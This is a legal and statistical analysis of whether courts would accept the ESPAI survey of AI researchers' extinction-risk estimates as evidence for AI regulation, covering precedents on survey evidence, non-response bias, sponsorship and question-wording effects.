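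A state defending an AI law will cite *Florida Bar* whenever a developer objects to gaps in a survey. Kennedy's main complaint would hardly apply to the ESPAI, because much of it is public. But the state's position would be weaker than the Bar's in two ways. The challengers in *Florida Bar* did not rebut the surveys, and a developer with money and expert witnesses will. The Bar's rule also imposed only a short delay, and lawyers could still advertise on television, on billboards and in the telephone directory. A law that keeps a model off the market until it passes a test imposes a heavier burden, so a judge may want better evidence for it.

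### *Borgner* and the two telephone surveys

Seven years later, in *Borgner v. Brooks* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld a law relying almost entirely on surveys. If a Florida dentist advertised a specialty that neither the state's dental board nor the American Dental Association recognised, the law required the dentist to disclose that in the advertisement. Richard Borgner, a dentist with credentials in implants from a private academy, argued that the requirement violated the First Amendment. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the decision, two to one.

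The board had commissioned two telephone surveys. The judges found the 2000 survey, of 500 Florida residents, more persuasive. About 64% of respondents believed that the state had directly or indirectly certified a dentist who advertised as "certified by a board as a specialist", and about 58% believed the same of a dentist who advertised simply as a specialist. In the 1998 survey, of 1,000 residents, 81% said they would be more likely to visit a dentist certified by the American Dental Association. A political scientist with expertise in surveys explained those results in an affidavit.

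The majority wrote that survey data are "certainly one way to prove the existence of an identifiable harm". The harm was the mistaken belief, which the surveys suggested most consumers held. The judges added that courts tolerate required disclosures more readily than outright bans on speech. That could help a state defend an AI law that requires developers to publish test results, although a developer would answer that a short disclaimer in an advertisement is a much smaller burden.

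The majority reviewed the survey evidence less thoroughly than the *Reference Guide* recommends. It gave the number of completed interviews but no response rate. It treated answers to a general question about board certification as judgments of Borgner's own credentials. It also cited no test of whether the disclaimer works. Such a test would compare the answers of one group shown an advertisement with the disclaimer and another group shown the same advertisement without it. The majority instead reasoned that more information would help consumers choose.

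Judge Hill dissented. He thought that the only harm the board had identified was that dentists like Borgner might gain a competitive edge, and that this did not justify burdening truthful speech. He also thought that the disclaimer might mislead people into believing the academy was bogus, and that the board had not shown this confusion to be less likely than the confusion the disclaimer was meant to prevent. A developer challenging an AI statute could likewise argue that the survey does not prove a harm serious enough to justify the law and that nobody has tested the remedy.

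Hill also noted that the board had filed the surveys late and incompletely. The trial judge had sympathised with the dentists' complaint about this but did not need to rule on it, because he found the surveys "altogether insufficient" anyway. Hill would at least have sent the case back for a ruling on whether to strike the surveys. A state that plans to use a survey in court should disclose it early and in full.

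The Supreme Court declined to hear *Borgner v. Florida Board of Dentistry* (2002). Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that the case was an excellent opportunity to clarify how the First Amendment applies to commercial speech and to guide lower courts on state-required disclaimers. Thomas had joined the majority in *Florida Bar* and Ginsburg the dissent, so justices from both sides of that case wanted clearer rules. A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the decision below. The *Borgner* decision therefore binds federal trial courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and a developer elsewhere can ask a judge not to follow it.

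### Whether the survey fits the law

States have lost cases when their evidence concerned something slightly different from what the law restricted. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Its evidence included a roadside survey of drivers' drinking habits and blood alcohol. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law treated the sexes differently, and it found the evidence inadequate. As Diamond and colleagues point out, the survey was biased because when a man and a woman had both been drinking, the man was likely to be the one driving. The survey also did not distinguish weak beer, the only drink the law covered, from other alcohol.

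Appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to lawyers' advertising. In *Alexander v. Cahill* (2010), the Second Circuit struck down several New York restrictions, including bans on some client testimonials and on attention-getting techniques unrelated to a lawyer's competence, but upheld a 30-day limit on approaching accident victims, much like the one in *Florida Bar*. New York had relied heavily on a report by a bar association task force rather than on a survey of consumers, and the court found too little evidence that the banned advertisements misled anyone. The case suggests that professionals' recommendations may not be enough to justify a restriction when they are a state's main evidence.

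In *Public Citizen v. Louisiana Attorney Disciplinary Board* (2011), Louisiana defended its rules on lawyer advertising with focus groups and surveys of the public and of lawyers. The Fifth Circuit struck down a ban on mentioning past results because the survey answers did not show that truthful statements about past cases were misleading. But it found the same research sufficient to uphold a ban on nicknames and mottos that imply an ability to get results.

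A court could divide an AI statute in the same way. Researchers' answers about extinction might help justify testing models for the ability to escape human control, but they would give little support to a section requiring labels on AI-generated images. For that section, the state would do better to cite the respondents' concern about deepfakes. Lawmakers should support each provision with answers to the survey question that bears on it, rather than rely on one estimate of extinction risk for the whole act.

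### The polls in *Atkins*

The Justices disagreed sharply about survey methods in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held, six to three, that executing people with intellectual disabilities is cruel and unusual punishment. Under the Eighth Amendment, the answer depends partly on society's "evolving standards of decency", so the majority looked for signs of a national consensus. It relied mainly on the growing number of states that had banned such executions. In a footnote quoted in FindLaw's *Eighth Amendment Mathematics Part Two*, Justice Stevens added that polls showed "a widespread consensus among Americans" that the practice was wrong.

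The polls came from an appendix to an amicus brief. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote a separate dissent partly to object to the weight the majority gave them. He cited the first edition of the manual that contains the *Reference Guide* and measured the polls against its criteria. None of the 27 polls disclosed its target population or sampling methods. Most asked only whether people with intellectual disabilities should receive the death penalty, so the answers could not show whether respondents would accept it in rare cases. For a few polls, the brief did not identify who had conducted them. Rehnquist thought that a party who wanted the Court to give weight to such polls should offer them at trial, where the other side could cross-examine their sponsors.

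The majority said the polls were by no means dispositive and merely supported what the state laws already showed. It did not defend the polls' methods. A developer can quote Rehnquist against the ESPAI if the survey appears only in a brief, and a state can avoid that objection by calling a witness. The majority's approach suggests that judges will accept an imperfect survey more readily when it agrees with stronger evidence of another kind. For an AI law, that evidence could include test results, documented incidents and developers' own reports.

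### Surveys that ask for a forecast

None of these cases concerned AI. Before relying on them, a lawyer on either side should search court dockets for briefs or rulings that cite the ESPAI, because a judge's view of that survey would matter more than any analogy to these cases.

The surveys in *Florida Bar*, *Borgner* and *Atkins* are imperfect analogies for surveys of AI researchers because they asked people about their own reactions or views. Floridians reported how they felt about lawyers' letters and what they took a dentist's advertisement to mean, and the poll respondents in *Atkins* gave their opinion of a punishment. In each case the answers were close to the fact the court needed. If 27% of the people who receive a letter think less of lawyers, the profession's reputation has already been damaged, whether or not those people are right. An AI researcher who answers 5% is estimating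 the chance of an event outside their own mind, and even a perfect survey cannot show that the estimate is right.

Diamond and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hypothetical survey, taken a few days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, that asked people whether they would volunteer for military service if someone bombed Washington. The survey would have measured their predictions well but might still have been a very poor guide to what they would do. Diamond and colleagues warn that surveys are unlikely to predict accurately when respondents have little experience of the subject or when the hypothetical is "far removed from reality or imaginable reality". A developer will quote that passage. The state's best answer is that it cites the survey of AI researchers to show what they predict, which Diamond and colleagues agree such a survey can measure.

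Courts sometimes use surveys to make predictions. In 2021 a federal court in Missouri used one to predict how workers would respond to a vaccine mandate for federal contractors. In *California v. Ross* (2019), another federal court used surveys to show that a citizenship question would make some people less likely to take part in the census. Both predictions were about what the respondents, or people like them, would do. AI researchers know more than most people about the technology, but they don't have the kind of inside knowledge about humanity's survival that workers have about their own intentions.

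In one respect, the closest precedents are surveys of scientists, which courts have used to decide whether specialists generally accept a technique or theory. In *People v. Williams* (2006), a New York court let an expert testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses, based partly on a published survey of researchers in that field. The survey asked respondents how much they published and compared the more productive with the less productive. The answers suggested that the respondents were leading researchers. A similar check would strengthen the ESPAI, since a developer may claim that the survey's respondents are junior or marginal.

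Expert disagreement can also help a government defend a law. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded lie-detector evidence from trials. The Court relied partly on the lack of scientific consensus that the technique was reliable, a lack that surveys of specialists had helped to show. A state could argue by analogy that it may restrict a technology while informed people disagree about its safety. The analogy is limited because *Scheffer* concerned what evidence a court must hear, not a burden on free speech.

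Diamond and colleagues say that a survey of scientists must reflect "a representative group of recognized experts" who answered questions about the relevant issue. The eyewitness researchers in *Williams* met this standard because they judged a body of experiments in their own field. The ESPAI respondents are recognised experts in building and studying AI systems, but a developer will deny that this makes them experts on the probability of human extinction.

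## Who answered, who did not, and who was asking

Of the researchers the ESPAI team reached in 2023, 85% did not answer. Nobody knows what they think about extinction, and a developer can argue that those who answered were already worried about it. The state needs a reply to that argument even if it cites the survey only to show that researchers are concerned, because that is a claim about researchers in general.

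### Response and completion rates

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2023 rate is the share of people with working email addresses who answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues had started with about 21,800 names, so about 13% of the authors they wanted to reach answered.

The completion rate also rose, from 73% of respondents in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If everyone who dropped out was less worried than everyone who finished, the 2023 median would stay about the same, but the 2022 median could fall almost to zero. It would be at about the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers, and AI Impacts reports that 25% of respondents that year put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. This worst case is unlikely, but it gives a state another reason to cite the 2023 survey instead.

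Grace and colleagues describe their 15% response rate as typical for a large expert survey. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that the team tried as hard as most, but not that the researchers who didn't respond agree with those who did. A commenter named lilly made this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and added that several medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

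### How much the missing answers could matter

The error from non-response is the share of researchers who did not respond multiplied by the difference between them and the respondents. Among respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result. If only 48% of non-respondents would have done so, then with a 15% response rate the true figure for everyone is 49.5%, which is less than a majority. With an 85% response rate, the same ten-point difference would move the result by only 1.5 points.

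Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, the survey shows only that between 8.7% and 93.7% of those contacted would have given at least 5%. The response rate was 15%, and 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, which is 8.7% of everyone contacted. The lower and upper limits assume that none or all of the other 85% would have done so. Neither extreme is plausible, but choosing a figure between them requires evidence beyond the survey answers.

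A more useful calculation asks how much likelier worried researchers would have to be to respond. Suppose that a share *p* of all researchers would give at least 5%, and that they are *r* times as likely to answer the survey as the rest. The share seen among respondents is then *s* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). Rearranging this gives the true share:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

The table applies the formula to the two figures from the 2023 outcome question that a state is most likely to cite.

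| Response of the worried group relative to the rest (*r*) | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely (the survey's result) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.38 times as likely | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| Twice | 41% | 23% |
| Three times | 32% | 17% |

If worried researchers (those who would give at least 5%) were more than 1.38 times as likely to answer as the others, the median among all researchers would be below 5%. Response rates of slightly more than 17% for the worried researchers and slightly less than 13% for the others would be enough. The 10% median on the loss-of-control question is even more fragile. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would fall below 10% if those researchers were 1.05 times as likely to answer as the others.

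The threefold scenario comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who replied to lilly in the same discussion. He roughly estimated that it would cut the share giving at least 10% from 40% to 20%, but he thought it implausible. He said even a twofold difference would surprise him, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. The largest differences he saw between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5 times. He thought a similar difference was possible here, in either direction, so the reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

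If Christiano is right, a large minority of researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the survey is good evidence of widespread concern. But a factor of 1.5 is larger than 1.38, so a state that accepts his estimate cannot be confident that *most* researchers put the chance at 5% or more. It should write "most respondents" in its finding.

### Whether worried researchers were likelier to answer

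The best evidence would be answers from a sample of the people who ignored the survey. The team does not have those answers, so it relies on indirect arguments, some of which have little to do with opinion.

The survey's strongest precaution was its invitation, which in 2023 gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to the theory tested in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, refusals cause error when the topic affects whether people take part, so hiding the topic should reduce that error. In an experiment described in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, more people responded when researchers did not tell them that the survey was about politics.

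The emails did not fully hide that the survey would ask about extinction. They gave some of the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts plays down the links, arguing that the 2022 results page takes a while to reach extinction, but the 5% figure is in the second item of that page's summary. The earlier surveys had also received a lot of press coverage. The stated topic, "the future of AI progress", may also appeal more to people who expect dramatic change, good or bad.

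People who opened the survey could view up to three pages before they had to answer anything, and the third mentioned human extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering a question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If all 492 had answered and given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to about 49%. Many probably left for other reasons, so the real effect should be much smaller.

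The $50 payment could also affect the mix of opinions, because it gives people a reason to answer even if the subject bores or annoys them. It raised the response rate, but the extra respondents may or may not have been less worried. Either side in a lawsuit could check by comparing the answers of the paid and unpaid trial groups, if the data include group membership. The comparison could use only answers from the first few days, because the unpaid group later received the same offer, and the numbers would be small. When lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample, Grace replied that the team had tried $100 and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

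The low drop-out rate is weaker evidence against non-response bias than it looks. AI Impacts reasons that if many researchers had refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction, others would have quit on reaching those questions, and hardly anyone did. But someone halfway through a 16-minute survey with a $50 reward has a good reason to finish, even if the same questions would have kept them from starting.

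AI Impacts also argues that committed worriers were too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the form illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". The small size of this group does limit the influence of people who work on AI safety. Even if everyone in the group gave at least 5%, removing them would leave about 53% of the remaining respondents at that level. But other respondents had strong opinions too. The next answer down, "a lot", described people who had thought enough to have their own views, and the group sizes in the article's appendix imply that about 41% of respondents chose one of these two answers.

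### Respondents who had thought little about it

The team's best reply is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject gave a median answer of 5% to the extinction questions, the same as the full sample's median for the general and 100-year questions. The median for respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%. The form's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", while "a little" meant the subject had come up in conversation a few times.

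People who have hardly considered a risk are unlikely to take a fifteen-minute survey out of worry about it, and they are less likely to have heard of the team or its earlier surveys. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% median. A state should put it in the record, but should first recompute the figure from the public data because the tables in the article's appendix are inconsistent.

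But the comparison covers only people who took part, so it would miss any researchers who have thought hard about extinction, consider the idea foolish and refuse to answer surveys about it, however many there were.

The reply also weakens the state's case, because to show that the sample is fair, the state has to emphasise people who have barely considered the question, and their answers are poor evidence of how large the risk is. Christiano saw this as a bigger problem than non-response. In his reading, typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about AI's impacts, but their intuitive reaction is that a range of bad outcomes is plausible. A developer could quote that description to support its argument that the survey collected conjecture.

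### What is known about the people who refused

In 2024 the team gave tens of thousands of researchers a link they could use to explain why they did not want to take part, and only 12 used it. Two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

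AI Impacts suggests on this basis that about 10% of non-respondents may have had such motives, though it doubts that the share is that high. About 53% of all researchers would give at least 5% if 10% of non-respondents had them and would all have answered below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered. If the share was two in twelve, the figure would be just under 50%. Twelve volunteers are far too few to show which figure is more accurate.

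Researchers who refused the survey gave the press different reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Some sceptics did take part. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

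A better test would be to draw a random sample of the researchers who did not respond, offer them much more than $50, follow up by phone, and ask only the outcome question and one extinction question. AI Impacts says it could learn more about bias by paying some people much more. By lilly's estimate, payments for the 2023 survey totaled about $138,000, and a follow-up with a few hundred people would cost less. A state that expects a lawsuit should consider paying for a follow-up before it legislates, because the developer may run one if the state does not.

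### Groups that answered less often

The team looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Several groups were under-represented among respondents, but correcting for this would not consistently raise or lower the result.

| Group | Participation | How their answers differed | Effect of correcting the imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median as academics | Little or none |
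| Women | About 66% of the base rate | Fewer extreme predictions, good or bad | Slightly lower risk |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the base rate | 59% gave at least 5%, against 58% overall | Almost none |
| Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia | 84% of the base rate | Median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for North America and Europe | Higher risk |

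Women made up about one in ten of the researchers in each sample. Even if the share of women whose estimate was at least 5% were 20 percentage points below the share of men, correcting for women's underrepresentation would lower the overall figure by less than one point. The imbalance among researchers from Asia weakens the developer's case, because a representative sample would probably have reported more risk on the extinction questions.

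The share of researchers giving at least 5% fell with experience, from 54% among those with five or more years in their current field to 51% among those with ten or more and 48% among those with twenty or more. AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on answers, which is true when seniority is measured by citations, but the decline with experience deserved more attention. The groups overlap and the table doesn't give their sizes, so the decline may be partly chance. Even so, a state should not claim that most veteran researchers share the majority's view.

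Earlier surveys had the same imbalance. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents had on average 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for a sample of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, although statistical tests suggest they were not due to chance. A witness may also be asked why that comparison lists 406 respondents when the paper counts 352. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, also found that respondents were less cited and more likely to work in academia than non-respondents.

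These comparisons rule out some explanations for the 5% median, such as a shortage of industry researchers, but they do not measure whether people declined to answer because of their opinions. Two researchers with the same gender, job, degree and citation count can disagree completely about extinction, and if only the worried one answers, demographic comparisons will not reveal it. In the 2016 paper, the team acknowledges that it cannot exclude bias from characteristics it did not measure.

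### Whether conference authors are the right people to ask

Even if everyone invited had responded, the surveys would show a legislature only what authors at certain venues think. Many of those authors are early in their careers, and publishing a paper on machine learning does not require knowledge of biological weapons, military command or how societies survive disasters.

Mitchell objected that the 2023 list omitted FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Researchers who publish there have studied harm from AI more directly than most machine-learning researchers, but many of them, like van Erven, may regard extinction as a distraction from present problems, so including them could have lowered the figures. The lists also miss people who build advanced systems inside companies and do not publish. For a statute aimed at the most powerful models, this second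 gap may matter more, because these people may know the most about what unreleased models can do.

The list could also lead the survey to understate the risk. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, pointed out that people become AI researchers partly because they find AI promising. Any survey that asks a profession about the dangers of its own work has this problem.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of specialists matters little for predictions about timing. In a 2017 survey, AI experts predicted a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2061, and roboticists predicted the same chance by 2065. Grace and colleagues obtained a similar date, 2057, from machine-learning researchers, but warned that the groups might still differ on other subjects, which would include extinction.

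### Funding and ties to AI safety

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Open Philanthropy is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Open Philanthropy also supported the 2016 survey, as did the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Grace and some of her co-authors worked. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey but went bankrupt before paying for it.

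AI Impacts also accepts that its team's listed affiliations connect it with the AI safety community. The team thanked two prominent advocates of action on AI risk, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, in its acknowledgements for 2023.

A sponsor could affect the result by attracting sympathetic respondents. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction. Some invitations had no logo. The logos all produced response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Two logos could also attract equal numbers of people with quite different opinions, which response rates would not show.

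A better argument against this kind of influence is that the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown. If its growing reputation had drawn in many more worried researchers, the median should have risen since then.

A sponsor could also influence the analysis. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it for the funders. The first point may not help in court, since a developer will say that the money is easy to find because the funders like the results. The state would do better to cite the public data and the preregistered plan, which allow a hostile expert to repeat the analysis without trusting the team.

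Under *Turner*, a legislature may rely on evidence from interested parties, so the funding does not disqualify the survey. The state should still describe the funding in the committee report, because a judge who first learns of it from the developer may wonder what else the state left out.

Open data and preregistration do not remove the sponsor's influence over which questions the team asked. Dietterich's main complaint was that the questionnaire concentrates on how much people should worry instead of analysing particular risks and ways to reduce them. Reanalysing the data cannot resolve that complaint, because it depends on how the questions affected the answers.

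## How the wording changes the answer

The ESPAI team assigned question versions at random, so anyone can check how much the wording affected the answers. Some of the 2023 answers are hard to reconcile with each other, and a developer's lawyer is likely to raise this with any witness who presents the survey.

### Inconsistent answers in 2023

An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Yet the median answer was 10% on the loss-of-control question and 5% on the general one, which covers disasters from AI advances of any kind. The mean was also higher on the loss-of-control question, at 19.4% against 16.2%.

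Each respondent saw only one of these questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Part of the gap may be chance. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In the loss-of-control group, 51% of 661 people gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of 1,321 people in the general group. Random assignment alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. But the 2022 survey had the same two medians, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

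If the wording did cause the gap, the most likely reason is that the loss-of-control question suggests how the disaster would happen. People often judge a specific story more probable than a general statement that includes it, because the story is easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control advanced AI.

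AI Impacts combines the versions to argue that researchers as a whole put the total risk at 5% or more. One group gave at least 5% for the risk overall, another for the risk within 100 years, and a third for the risk from loss of control alone. The total must be at least as high as the narrower risks it includes. But by the same logic, the loss-of-control median would show that researchers put the total risk at 10% or more, and the group asked the general question did not. A witness testifying about the total risk should rely on the general question alone.

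The outcome question is harder to reconcile with the general one. It is conditional on HLMI existing and covers any extremely bad result, so one would expect higher answers to it. Its mean answer was only 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since AI that falls short of HLMI could also cause a disaster, but that would explain the difference only if respondents considered such a disaster quite likely.

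The format of the questions probably matters more than random assignment, which cannot explain this gap because nearly everyone who answered the general question had already answered the outcome question. On the outcome question, respondents had to divide 100% among five results, so each point they gave to the worst result left one less for the others. The general question offered a single empty box and no alternatives. Both medians were 5%, so the format mainly affected people who gave higher numbers.

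The same people answered both questions, so the public data should show how many gave a higher probability on the general question than on the outcome question. A developer could use that count to argue that individual researchers do not hold stable estimates, so a state should check it before citing either figure.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

Wording had a much larger effect on answers about timing. The team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which is the definition of HLMI, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

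| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. Respondents may not see the two milestones as equivalent. The questions also had different introductions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about that occupation may have led them to give later dates.

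The answers also depended on whether the team fixed the probabilities or the years. The team gave half the respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would be until HLMI was that likely. It gave the other half a number of years, usually 10, 20 or 50, and asked how likely HLMI was to exist by then. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group put it 34 years away.

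AI researchers know more about the pace of their own field than about how humanity might end. A developer can therefore argue that the researchers' extinction estimates are at least as sensitive to the form of the question as their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. The state can reply that the medians on all four catastrophe questions were 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts describes as a robust finding. But the three extinction questions differ by only a few words, and all four questions ask for percentages. AI Impacts has not reported testing extinction with a change in format like the one that doubled the HLMI forecasts.

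### The "1 in X" experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate predictions, tested a larger change in wording on members of the public. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated several risks to humanity. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

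The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. It showed people ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X to give the risk a "1-in-X" chance of happening.

| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | How many times lower |
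|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These estimates differ by a factor of about 600,000, which would greatly change any calculation of a law's benefits. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

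Ezra Karger, who led the research, discusses the result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks people who give a low percentage often don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who in his paraphrase told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

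People in the experiment saw examples of rare events and also switched from percentages to odds, and either change could have lowered their answers. A commenter under the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing one group very rare events written as percentages and another group ordinary events written as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

A later test suggests that the examples influenced the answers considerably. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been trying to convey that the risk was very small.

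### Whether the experiment undermines the 5%

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI respondents who typed 5% had a much smaller chance in mind. One is that people who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt they should enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. This does not explain the experiment's result, in which a group whose median answer was 5% later gave a median answer of 1 in 15 million. Many of these people probably had no precise number in mind to round. They may have looked for an answer that meant "unlikely, but worth worrying about" on whatever scale they were given.

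She next argues that many researchers gave much higher answers, and that someone who types 50% is clearly not trying to express a tiny chance. This is persuasive about the high answers, but the median depends on people who typed numbers around 5%, and those numbers could still be too high even if the 50% answers are sincere.

Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give somewhat higher estimates than the rest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if reflection brought other rare events to mind and so lowered estimates. But people who find a risk alarming are also more likely to think about it a lot, so this comparison cannot show how reflection affects estimates.

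She argues more convincingly that the effect was extreme, that she knows of only one case of it, and that it may not occur among people with a strong quantitative education. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly commented under the announcement that the format probably affected the tournament's experts less because most had already thought through their views. This defence is weaker for ESPAI, in which about 59% of respondents did not claim to have thought about the subject enough to have their own views. Another commenter pointed out that the effect could be much weaker among experts and still matter. If the new format lowered researchers' estimates only 10,000-fold, 5% would become 1 in 200,000.

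Grace's best point is that the lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate. Karger's later test supports this, because people who pick the lowest number on a list are no more likely to be right than people who type 5%. Odds also cause mistakes. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number.

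The experiment therefore gives a developer no basis for telling a court that AI researchers really believe the risk is one in millions. The developer could use it to argue that the percentage a respondent types may not reflect a stable belief about the size of a very uncertain risk. That argument weakens a state's case much more if the state relies on 5% as the size of the risk than if it cites the survey as evidence of concern.

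In the 2024 interview, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" form on experts or superforecasters. Either side in a lawsuit could pay to test it on AI researchers, asking one random group for a percentage and another for odds, with and without examples. It would also help to show respondents their answer in a second form, such as "5 in every 100", and let them change it. If the median stayed near 1 in 20, the state would have a strong answer to the criticism.

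### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the extinction questions to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody can work out the probability of extinction alone from the answers. A respondent who thinks there is a 4.9% chance of disempowerment and a 0.1% chance of extinction answers 5%, and so does one who thinks the reverse.

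Respondents have to decide for themselves what "similarly" means. If AI systems made every important decision while people lived comfortably but could not take back control, one researcher might count that as severe disempowerment and another might not. They would then give different answers even if they agreed completely about what will happen. A permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control its population raises the same difficulty, because most people would have lost power but a few would hold it.

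The choice of outcome can greatly change the estimate. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but a 12% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of the world's population. AI Impacts adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, so a person who reads only the shorter phrase may misunderstand which dangers respondents considered.

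The survey's 5% figure covers both extinction and disempowerment, and the results don't show how much of it reflects each. This creates a problem for a statute aimed at one cause. Tests for whether a model can help to make a biological weapon address a route to mass death, while tests for whether it can evade human control are more relevant to disempowerment. A future survey could define disempowerment and ask separate random groups about each outcome.

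### What the questions assume

Thomas Dietterich declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that questions framed this way promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He objected that some of them require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, an assumption not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

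The objection about HLMI applies only to the outcome question, which assumes that HLMI will exist. This assumption changes the result only modestly unless a respondent seriously doubts it. For example, someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad result if it does, puts the combined chance at 4%. A state can meet the objection by saying in its finding that the answers assume HLMI.

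Dietterich's point about alarming conclusions is stronger. Respondents could enter zero, and a median of zero would have been reassuring. But the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is already an alarming chance of human extinction. Respondents who thought the risk was real but below 1% had to type a decimal, and the form included no examples of very small probabilities.

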